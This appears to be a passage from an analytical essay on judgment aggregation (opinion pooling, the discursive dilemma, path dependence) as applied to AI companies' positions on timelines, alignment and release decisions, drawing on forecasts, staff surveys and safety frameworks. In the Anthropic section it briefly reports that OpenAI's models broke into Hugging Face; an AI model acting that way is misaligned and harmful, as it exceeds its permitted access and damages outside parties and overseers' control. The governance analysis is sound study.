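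When building requires every premise, voting on each premise separately can only make a company more likely to build, but averaging credences premise by premise can also make it less likely. Suppose one person gives each of two premises a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.1. The average for each premise is 0.5, and multiplying these averages gives 0.25. Multiplying each person's own probabilities first gives 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. A company that builds when the probability of both premises is above 0.35 would hold back if it used the first method and build if it used the second.

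### What each way of pooling preserves

*Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of people's credences in each possible combination of S and T. *Geometric pooling* multiplies their credences in each combination, takes the root (the cube root for three equally weighted people), and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| | Both | Only S | Only T | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
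| Ben | 9% | 81% | 1% | 9% |
| Cara | 9% | 1% | 81% | 9% |
| Linear pool | 33.0% | 30.3% | 30.3% | 6.3% |
| Geometric pool | 45.6% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 10.5% |

Linear pooling does what List and Pettit proved impossible for yes-or-no judgments. It works for every set of credences, can count everyone equally, treats all propositions alike, and always gives a result that obeys the laws of probability. McConway and Wagner proved in the early 1980s that, when there are at least three possibilities, a group whose credences obey those laws must use linear pooling if its credence in each proposition is to depend only on its members' credences in that proposition, and if it is to rule out whatever they all rule out.

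But linear pooling creates a connection between S and T that none of the three believes in. The pooled credence in T is 63 per cent, falling to 52 per cent if S is true and rising to 83 per cent if S is false. Robert Laddaga made this objection in 1977, and Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner replied that a group has no general duty to preserve its members' judgments of independence.

The connection makes sense if the company sees itself as unsure which of the three colleagues to trust. If powerful AI arrives within five years, Ann and Ben will have forecast it well and Cara badly. The company should then listen more to Ann and Ben about alignment too, and Ben is a pessimist, which favours 0.33. But if skill at forecasting timelines is no evidence of skill at judging alignment, the connection is only a product of the arithmetic, and the case for 0.40 is stronger.

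With linear pooling, the result also depends on whether a company averages credences before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose only Ben and Cara report credences in S, and their average is 0.5. They then see a test result that is nine times as likely if S is true as if it is false. If the company updates its official figure directly, the figure rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If Ben and Cara each update first, to 0.99 and 0.5, their new average is only 0.74.

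Geometric pooling gives 0.9 in either order. In the table it also keeps S and T independent, at 67.5 per cent each, but the result depends on how finely the company divides the possibilities. The group's credence in "both" is 46 per cent if the company pools all four combinations, and 26 per cent if it pools only "both" and "not both", so a threshold of 0.35 again gives opposite decisions. If one person gives a combination zero credence, the group's credence in it is also zero, however confident everyone else is.

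Dietrich and List's survey *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016) defends linear pooling as a fair procedure but not as a good way to use evidence. For that purpose they prefer geometric pooling when people have the same information, and a third method, which multiplies credences without taking a root, when each person has private information. Staff at AI companies read the same published papers but see different internal results, so neither method fits them exactly.

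In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling Generalized* (2017), Dietrich and List also develop a premise-based approach. The group's credence in each premise depends only on its members' credences in that premise, but this need not hold for other propositions. Under several sets of assumptions, the group must average its members' credences in the premises. These averages do not determine the group's credence in the conclusion. If S and T each get 63 per cent, the credence that both are true can be anything from 27 to 63 per cent. The figure of 40 per cent requires the company to assume that S and T are independent. A company that uses this approach should therefore state how it thinks the premises are connected.

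### Turning credences back into statements

Companies rarely publish a full set of probabilities. They write that powerful AI is close or that a safeguard works, so somebody has to decide how high a credence must be to justify such a statement. Suppose a company states whatever its linear pool makes more likely than not. It says that S is true (63 per cent), that T is true (63 per cent), and that they are not both true (67 per cent). This brings back the contradiction, even though the underlying credences are coherent. A chief executive with the same credences and threshold would also contradict herself, so the problem does not depend on disagreement between colleagues.

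Philosophers call this the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. Someone who accepts every claim that is at least that likely will accept that each ticket will lose and also that one will win.

Douven and Romeijn (2007), in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, use the similarity between the discursive dilemma and the lottery paradox to prove a variation on List and Pettit's theorem. If an employee is drawn at random, the probability that they accept a claim equals the share of staff who accept it, so majority voting accepts a claim when that probability is above one half. Their result covers a larger class of voting rules than List and Pettit's, including some that do not settle each proposition separately, but it makes different assumptions about the agenda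 and the profiles that can arise.

As with supermajority voting, a probability threshold above two-thirds prevents the company from accepting S, T and the denial of "S and T" together. Longer documents need higher thresholds. If a company publishes sixty independent claims, each 95 per cent likely, the chance that they are all true is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. The statement that at least one is false is therefore more than 95 per cent likely, so a company that states whatever is at least 95 per cent likely must publish it along with all sixty claims.

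Choosing a different threshold does not completely solve this problem. In *From Degrees of Belief to Binary Beliefs* (2018), Dietrich and List consider rules that decide whether to accept each proposition based only on the probability assigned to it. When the propositions are sufficiently interconnected, no such rule always produces consistent and complete beliefs while accepting whatever is certain. If the rule may leave questions open but must still accept whatever follows from the propositions already accepted, it can accept only certainties, so a company that followed it could accept almost no claims about timelines or alignment.

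The alternative is to judge the propositions together, for example by accepting the most likely combination. That always gives a consistent position, but it can be misleading. In the linear pool, the most likely combination is that S and T are both true, at 33 per cent. The company would announce both premises and would seem to be required by its rule to build, although it thinks the odds are two to one against both being true. It would do better to publish the 33 per cent and base the decision on that.

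### Agreement for opposite reasons

Staff also differ in what they want, and two people who disagree about both facts and values can still favor the same decision. For example, a company's head of products and head of research might both want to build powerful models. The head of products thinks alignment is probably tractable, and expects great benefits if it is and serious harm if it isn't. The head of research thinks alignment is probably not tractable, and wants the models in order to study why. If it is tractable, she would think the company was needlessly adding to a dangerous race. The table scores building relative to not building, which is set at zero.

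| | Credence in T | Value of building if T is true | Value if T is false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of products | 0.9 | +1 | −2 | +0.7 |
| Head of research | 0.1 | −2 | +1 | +0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last row averages the credences and the values separately, then calculates the expected value from those averages. By this calculation, the company should not build, even though everyone in the table wants to.

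Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* that this problem is general. Roughly, if a group combines its members' probabilities in one step and their values in another, it cannot always respect unanimous preferences unless it makes somebody a dictator. A company that lets its technical staff settle the probabilities and its board settle the values can reach a decision that everyone involved opposes.

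Mongin called agreement of this kind *spurious unanimity*, and doubted that a group should have to respect it. The two heads agree only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about T, and one would oppose building once they learned the truth. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) make the same point in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* with two men who agree to fight a duel, each because he is nearly certain of winning. The paper proposes that a group should have to respect unanimity only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. Under that weaker requirement, the group can average probabilities and values separately.

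Sunstein's defence of incompletely theorized agreements is reasonable when only the people who agree bear the consequences. But outsiders who would be harmed if the company built dangerous systems have no reason to be reassured by a consensus that would end as soon as its members learned whether alignment was tractable.

The conflict disappears if all members have the same values and the company averages their credences in each complete combination. The company's expected value for any action is then the average of its members' expected values, so if all of them expect building to be worse than holding back, the company does too.

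Averaging credences premise by premise gives no such guarantee. Suppose two colleagues share a threshold of 0.35, and one gives S and T credences of 0.9 and 0.3 while the other gives 0.3 and 0.9. Each has a credence of 0.27 that both are true, so each opposes building. But each premise averages 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for both, so the company builds. Averaging can produce a decision that everybody opposes with only two premises, while yes-or-no voting needs at least three. Geometric pooling over the four combinations of S and T does even worse here, giving a credence of 0.44 that both are true.

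A company whose staff want the same things and disagree only about the facts therefore has a strong reason to average their probabilities for whole combinations of claims. Probably no AI company's staff are that united, because even colleagues who share a commitment to safety can differ over how much risk the possible benefits would justify.

### When the judgments are numbers

Central banks face the problem with quantities instead of propositions. *The Discursive Dilemma in Monetary Policy* (Claussen and Røisland, 2016) models a board that sets an interest rate. Each member judges the premises, such as the state of the economy, and derives a preferred rate from them. The board can vote on the premises and calculate the rate, or vote on the rate directly. A majority vote on a number usually produces the *median*, the middle answer when all are put in order, because a majority would oppose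 moving away from it in either direction.

Suppose three members agree on a basic rate of 3 per cent, to which they add one point if inflation is too high and one point if the economy is growing too fast. One member sees both problems, one sees only inflation, and one sees only excessive growth. They prefer rates of 5, 4 and 4 per cent, so a direct vote gives 4. But the median adjustment is one point for each problem, so a vote on the premises gives 5.

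The board could avoid this conflict by averaging, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Both procedures would then give 4.33 per cent. Averaging fails when the premises are multiplied, as when the right rate depends on the gap between inflation and its target, multiplied by how strongly the bank should respond. The credences in S and T were also multiplied. *A Quantitative Discursive Dilemma* (2010), an earlier article by Claussen and Røisland, shows more generally that the form of the function connecting the premises to the conclusion determines whether a group can keep its numbers consistent.

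Forecasts of powerful AI often consist of a sum. A forecaster may estimate how long it will take to automate programming and how much longer it will then take to automate all other intellectual work:

| | Years to automate programming | Further years to automate the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Forecaster 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Forecaster 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Median | 2 | 1 | 7 |

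A company that added the median forecasts for each stage would announce three years, but two of its three forecasters expect seven. If S means arrival within five years, the sum of the medians would support S even though the median of the forecasters' totals would support its denial.

The same thing can happen inside one person's forecast. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI, runs a model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, setting every input to its median sometimes gives a date significantly different from the median date across all the runs.

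### One project, several dates

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo founded the project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He and his colleague Eli Lifland publish separate forecasts for milestones such as the *automated coder*, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

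The project could have averaged the two medians and announced mid-2029 as its single official date. That date would have matched neither man's median, and it would have hidden a disagreement that matters to anyone planning for the end of 2029, since Kokotajlo thought the milestone more likely than not by then and Lifland did not. Because the update gave both dates, one reader saw the difference between the two men and asked what accounted for it.

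In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when the automated coder would arrive in three ways: from how much AI speeds up programmers, from the revenue of the leading AI company, and from the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. Each author chose weights for the three estimates and combined them in a mixture, which is linear pooling applied to methods instead of people.

The authors then adjusted the model's results separately. Kokotajlo kept its date almost unchanged, moving it forward by a month. Lifland wanted a later date because the model might contain unknown mistakes and leave out shortages of training data. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought its forecast was overconfident, and lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent. Quoting the model's output as the project's belief would have misreported Lifland's and Halstead's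 views, even if the model had used each man's own inputs.

Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that the three methods gave almost the same answer. But he chose the inputs for all of them, and the project admits that its authors may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. He also set one input partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher, so an average of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates would count some of Lifland's opinion twice. Similar double counting is likely in any company where colleagues discuss timelines before filling in a survey.

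In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The milestone is more demanding than the automated coder, so its dates do not continue the April series. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50 per cent chance before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

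The agreement is weaker evidence than several independent forecasts of 2027 would be, because the authors say that one report influenced them more than any other source. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that estimate is too high, all the forecasts are probably too early. The methods in the update also give a wider range of dates than its headline suggests, with medians from February 2027 to mid-2028. thezvi accepts that timelines have shortened but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

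Lifland and colleagues put the probability that all white-collar work will be automated before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, depending on the author. A company that states whatever is more likely than not would have to affirm this claim for one author and deny it for another. Readers learn more from the range than they would from either statement.

These forecasts also do not directly support S, the claim that powerful AI will arrive within five years whatever the company does, because they are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Someone who cites them as evidence for S has to assume that a slowdown is unlikely, or that a slowdown by this company would make no difference, and the forecasters have not claimed either.

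### A scenario dated earlier than its authors' medians

The project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes month by month how AI might surpass people in 2027. Many readers took that date for a prediction. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

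Lifland said in episode *50* of the AXRP podcast (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. That median was 2027. It moved to 2028 before publication, but by then the draft was nearly finished and rewriting it would have taken a lot of work. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 was their *modal* year, the most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later.

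The most likely year for an event can be earlier than the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, each of the next four years 15 per cent, and later years the remaining 20 per cent. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, but the chance of arrival does not reach 50 per cent until the end of 2029. The mode is a reasonable choice for a story, which has to happen at a particular time, but a poor one for an official forecast, because readers will assume that the forecaster expects the event by then.

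When AI Futures Project published a new model with later median forecasts, several newspapers compared the old modal year with the new median and reported a delay. The project pointed out that these were different statistics. The newspapers also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's inputs, which were the default. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 to December 2030, and the newspapers should have compared those two dates. The project later made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

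So the scenario's date matched neither man's median, though nobody had averaged the estimates or taken a vote. One author's earlier estimate had become the project's public date, and the qualification was easy to miss.

### A gap that only resembles the dilemma

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly found in surveys that AI researchers expect AI to be able to do every task decades before it can do every job. It defines *high-level machine intelligence* as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and *full automation of labour* as the point when people could build machines to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so automating every occupation should not take longer than automating every task.

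The newest AI Impacts survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, gives a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It gives the same chance for the automation of all occupations by 2098, 56 years later. In the 2023 edition, the dates were 2047 and 2116.

Combining the answers of consistent people could not have produced this gap between tasks and occupations, although it looks like a group accepting a premise and rejecting what follows from it. Suppose every respondent thought that machines could do all occupations no later than they could do all tasks. If half of them expected machines to do every task by 2042, the same people would expect machines to do every occupation by then, so the median date for occupations could not be later than the one for tasks. Averaging their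 probabilities for each year would not produce the gap either, so the inconsistency must already be in the answers before they are combined.

AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, so no participant had to reconcile the conflicting dates. Researchers may picture something different when they read "every task" than "every occupation". According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks that different definitions and how it asked the questions may explain part of it.

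The survey is only a rough guide to opinion at AI companies. About 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The authors think staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journal from which the survey drew its sample.

A company that polled its own staff could have the same problem. It might report that they expect full automation within twenty years if it used one wording, and near the end of the century if it used the other. Neither a vote on the premises nor a better way of pooling the answers would help. The company would have to ask the same people both questions, show them any conflict between their answers, and ask which answer they want to keep.

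## Companies where executives and specialist teams decide, and positions adopted at different times

AI companies do not settle timelines, alignment or deployment by a staff vote, which is the most obvious reason to doubt that the discursive dilemma matters to them. A chief executive can decide all three questions alone or leave each to the people who know most about it, and colleagues talk to one another before anyone decides. These arrangements avoid the exact problem that Ann, Ben and Cara have when they vote, but several can recreate it in another form.

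### One person decides

If Ann runs the company and adopts her own views as its official position, the company accepts S, accepts T and builds. Its position is consistent because her views are. This procedure avoids the impossibility in List and Pettit's theorem by giving up anonymity, since Ann's opinion counts for more than anyone else's.

Ann may hold views that few of her staff share. In the earlier company of 100, 35 people would agree with an executive who held Ann's views. An executive who accepts neither premise would have the agreement of only five, and would overrule 65 people on timelines and 65 on alignment.

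She also gives up the accuracy that comes from combining many judgments. If she judges each premise correctly 70 per cent of the time, she builds with probability 0.49 when both premises are true and 0.21 when only one is. A committee of 11 equally reliable people who vote on each premise would build with probability 0.85 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. To match the committee, she would have to be right about each premise 92 per cent of the time.

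An executive can listen to her staff, so this is a little unfair to her. But if she adopts their majority view on each topic, the same contradiction arises even without a vote. She might well miss it if she took advice on timelines in March, on alignment in June and on the next model in September.

### What the developers' own rules say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who does what before the company releases a model. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. It judges whether the model has reached a threshold of dangerous capability and whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes every final decision and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The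 leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's own final decisions when needed. The board can reverse the leadership's decision.

So the objection is right about OpenAI's formal rules, but those rules still separate the people who judge the reasons from the person who makes the decision. The framework requires a model with "High" capability to have sufficient safeguards before release. If the advisory group finds that a model has reached that level and that its safeguards fall short, and the chief executive releases it anyway, the company's records contain two premises, a connecting rule and a decision that are jointly inconsistent. The chief executive can avoid this by officially disagreeing with the group about one of the premises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and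 the European Union, makes it harder to leave such a disagreement unstated, because it commits OpenAI to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the advisory group. The group that gives the reasons would then also make the decision, which seems an improvement. But its decision could still conflict with its reasons if it voted separately on capabilities, safeguards and release.

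These rules may not last. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before external release. It said the advisory group "may" review the resulting determinations. This is looser than the 2025 text, under which the group reviews every deployment the framework covers.

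Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decisions on whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and lists a version 3.3 that took effect in May 2026, so the division of work may have changed. Two deciders, like any even-numbered group, can tie on a premise and leave the company with no view of it.

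Google DeepMind gives the decision to a committee. Google DeepMind (2025) described a process in which staff write a *safety case*, an argument that they have reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level, and a governance body must approve it before general release. Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The current rules, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), include a new section on governance. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

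A committee that approves arguments resembles the courts Kornhauser and Sager analyzed. As in those courts, voting on each step of a safety case can give a different answer from voting on the whole case. A forum that decides by consensus avoids this problem if its members agree on each step as well as on the launch.

### Each premise to its own experts

A company might let its forecasters decide S and its safety researchers decide T, and then apply the connecting rule. List calls this the *distributed premise-based procedure*. Fewer people judge each premise, but they can spend all their time on it. The procedure is more accurate if this focus improves their judgment enough to make up for the smaller numbers.

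Take nine staff and three premises, S, T and F, all of which must be true for building to be right. If everyone votes on everything and is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about each premise with probability 0.90. If the company instead forms three teams of three, the result depends on how good the specialists become:

| | Right about each premise | Builds when all three are true | Builds when one is false |
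|---|---|---|---|
| Nine generalists, 70% reliable | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Teams of three, 75% reliable | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Teams of three, 85% reliable | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

Specialists who are right 85 per cent of the time reduce both kinds of error, which changing the voting procedure could not do. The break-even point is about 81 per cent. These results assume that the specialists judge independently, but three people who trained together and read the same papers may be closer to one judge than to three. A forecasting team can improve by checking its shorter-term forecasts against events, but a team judging whether alignment is tractable cannot easily check its judgments this way.

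Dividing the work has a cost that Dietrich and List proved in their work on expert rights. Suppose the forecasters all hold Ben's views and the safety researchers all hold Cara's:

| | S | T | We should build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters, who decide S | Yes | No | No |
| Safety researchers, who decide T | No | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | ? |

If the company respects both teams' rights, it accepts S and T, and its rule then requires it to build, even though everyone at the company opposes building. Majority voting on premises can produce a decision that everyone opposes only if there are at least three premises, but here two are enough.

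Dietrich and List call this a *liberal paradox*, after the economist Amartya Sen's proof that giving people the final say over their private affairs can conflict with respecting what everyone prefers. They prove that if an agenda's propositions are sufficiently connected, no procedure can handle every profile, give two or more people or teams the final say on at least one question each, accept whatever everybody accepts, and always stay consistent.

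The unanimous view should carry less weight than it seems to, because each team opposes building on the basis of its opinion about the other team's subject. Suppose each team acts as a single judge that is right 85 per cent of the time about its own subject and 60 per cent of the time about the other's, and that all four combinations of S and T were equally likely beforehand. Given the answers in the table, the probability that both premises are true is then about 63 per cent. The experts' answers therefore outweigh the unanimous opposition, although a company that was very afraid of building when it shouldn't might still hold back because of the 37 per cent chance of a mistake.

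The conflict often disappears if the teams tell each other what they think. Forecasters who accept the safety team's judgment about T will accept both premises and stop opposing building. If the forecasters hear the safety team's reasons and still reject T, the company has learned that well-informed colleagues do not trust the experts on whom its decision depends, and it should find out why before it builds.

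### When colleagues talk first

Discussion can remove the dilemma by changing one person's mind. If Ben convinces Cara that powerful AI is close, she accepts both premises, and majorities now support S, T and building. If Ben instead convinces Ann that alignment is intractable, a majority rejects T and opposes building. The company's decision therefore depends on who changes their mind.

Discussion can make a company's majority judgments consistent without getting staff to agree on everything. This happens if it leaves staff unidimensionally aligned, for instance along a line from most to least worried about AI, or if it reverses one of the three majorities.

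Discussion can also create the dilemma, so a company that stops partway through a discussion may be less consistent than if it had never started. Suppose that Ann accepts both premises, Ben accepts only S, and a third colleague, Dan, accepts neither. Majorities accept S, reject T and oppose building, which is consistent. Ann then persuades Dan with a good argument that alignment is tractable, but he still thinks powerful AI is far away. Dan now has the same views as Cara, so majorities accept both premises but still oppose building, even though the argument only moved him closer to Ann's views.

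People in a meeting may also only appear to agree. If the chief executive is certain that powerful AI is near, Cara may keep her doubts to herself. The minutes record unanimous support for S and a majority for T, and since her colleagues now expect her to favour building, she may go along with that too. The official position is consistent, but the three people's beliefs have not changed. Someone reading the minutes could not tell whether Cara had been persuaded. A manager could ask people for their views privately before and after the meeting, and ask anyone whose view changed which argument persuaded them. Someone who can't name one has probably deferred to a colleague. That may be sensible if the colleague knows more, but the company should not count the deferring person's agreement as a second opinion.

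Hiring and resignations can change the official position without anybody changing their mind. In the company of 100, 65 people oppose building. If the company builds anyway and 31 of the opponents resign, the 35 supporters become a majority of the 69 who remain. The contradiction is then gone, and a staff survey would show that most employees back the company's strategy.

In the reverse case, suppose the company holds back and the 35 people who accept both premises leave for a competitor that is building. Of the 65 who remain, 30 accept S and 30 accept T. Majorities at the company used to believe that powerful AI was close and that alignment was tractable, and majorities now reject both claims without any new evidence on either. Outsiders who see an AI company's stated views drift over several years should therefore ask how much of the staff has changed before they look for a scientific explanation.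 Hiring has the same effect when applicants choose employers whose published position they share.

### The order of decisions

Companies seldom decide all their questions at once. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) studies groups that take up propositions one at a time and treat earlier decisions as binding. If earlier decisions already imply an answer to the next question, the group accepts that answer. Otherwise, it adopts the majority's current opinion. List calls this a "priority-to-the-past" process, and calls the result *path-dependent* if it varies with the order of the questions.

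Ann, Ben and Cara can take the same three questions in different orders, with their rule fixed throughout:

| Order | First decision | Second decision | Third, implied by the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, T, building | Accept S | Accept T | Build |
| Building, S, T | Do not build | Accept S | Reject T |
| Building, T, S | Do not build | Accept T | Reject S |

In the first order, two of the three oppose building, but the company's earlier positions already commit it to build. In the second, the company has decided not to build and agreed that powerful AI is near, so it must declare alignment intractable although two of the three think otherwise. The majority is overruled on whichever question comes last. The question of whether to build comes last in two of the six possible orders, so the company builds in those two and holds back in the other four.

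List shows that path dependence of this kind arises exactly when the opinions a group brings to the questions violate certain conditions of rationality. The majority opinions of Ann, Ben and Cara violate these conditions because they are inconsistent. An executive deciding from her own consistent views would reach the same position whatever the order of the questions. When the order matters, whoever sets the agenda has power over the result. Ann would schedule the two premises first, while Ben and Cara would want to begin with the question of building.

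Under OpenAI's rules, the natural order is to judge a model's capabilities first, then its safeguards, then whether to release it. Suppose one reviewer thinks a model is dangerous and its safeguards poor, another thinks it is dangerous but well contained, and a third thinks it is harmless but its safeguards are poor. If they vote in that order, majorities find the model dangerous and the safeguards poor, so the company withholds it. But if management has already promised customers a launch date, the company has in effect decided on release first. If the reviewers then find the model dangerous, the company is committed to calling the safeguards adequate, though two of the three reviewers think them poor.

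Many AI companies decided to build before they settled the other questions, because their founders set them up for that purpose. If such a company also tells the public that building is right only when S and T are both true, it is committed to both premises before it has asked its forecasters or safety researchers. If its staff later reject one of the premises, the company must change its rule, reconsider whether it should exist or, most easily, ignore the staff.

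A company can also go back on an earlier decision, which List's process rules out. It should revise a belief about timelines when it gets better evidence, but it has more reason to keep a promise, because people make promises partly so that others can rely on them after circumstances change. The best compromise may be to say at the start what would release the company from its commitment. OpenAI does this for the case where another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that it remains more protective than the other developer.

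### Anthropic's pause pledge and its call for a slower frontier

Anthropic's public record in 2026 is a good test of these ideas, because the company withdrew one commitment about slowing down, and seven months later its chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

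Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* announced the change and gave its reasons. Tests had often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and a company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards on its own. The company also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This argument is a version of F, the claim that the outcome is safer because the company is at the frontier.

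On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the proposal for outside evaluators.

| Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Should Anthropic pause if its safeguards are inadequate? | Yes |
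| February 2026 | Should it do so without a significant lead over competitors? | No |
| September 2026 | Should the leading developers slow down together? | Yes |

The second and third answers are consistent because the February policy and the September essay address different questions. A company can refuse to slow down alone and still support a slowdown that others join. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the pledge, that others would carry on, does not apply to a slowdown that includes them.

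The first and second answers conflict, at least when Anthropic has no significant lead. Changed evidence could explain part of the reversal, since the company had more reason in 2023 than in 2026 to hope that governments would soon require similar safeguards of everybody. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it could have made the argument about careless competitors then. The pledge would also have become more expensive to keep as Anthropic earned more from its models, which could also explain the reversal. The public record fits either explanation. Either way, Anthropic abandoned a commitment when it no longer agreed with it, so List's assumption that earlier decisions bind later ones seems too strong for voluntary policies.

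New evidence may also have influenced the September essay. In the months before it, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Amodei wrote that AI systems improving their successors "is starting to happen across the industry". Such evidence makes slowing down more urgent, but it doesn't make it more useful for one company to slow down alone.

None of this is evidence of a discursive dilemma at Anthropic, because one man's essay and a company policy don't show how many of the staff accept F or wanted to keep the pledge. Outsiders can still check Anthropic's conduct against the reason it gave in February for not pausing alone, which depends on what its competitors do. Those competitors have begun to change what they do. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, OpenAI will also let outside organizations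 evaluate its models throughout development. If the other leading developers agreed to slow down and Anthropic refused, it could no longer defend the refusal with its February reason.

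## What staff surveys and reviewed risk reports show

A few documents from 2025 and 2026 record how several people's judgments contributed to one official conclusion. They include two surveys of Anthropic's staff, outside reviews of Anthropic's arguments about the risks of its models, and an open letter from more than 1,200 employees of AI companies. These documents give some indication of how opinion divides among a company's staff, which public statements by the company or its chief executive don't reveal.

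### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can take over the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic had designed automated tests to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them for the results to be useful. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

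Anthropic mainly asked staff whether Opus 4.6, with three months of improvements to the software around it, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Staff also described the model's strengths and weaknesses and estimated how much it increased their own productivity. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance.

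| | First answers | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted all five people who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with that one. For example, a respondent might say that the model could replace a researcher but could not handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company published the original answers, but its headline result was that 0 of 16 participants thought the model could become such a replacement within three months.

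That figure was wrong by one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". List and Pettit's distinction between not affirming a claim and affirming its denial applies here, because an answer to a different question is not a denial. METR thought the company should have reported fifteen answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer. It called the miscount a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the error.

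### What the follow-ups could and could not correct

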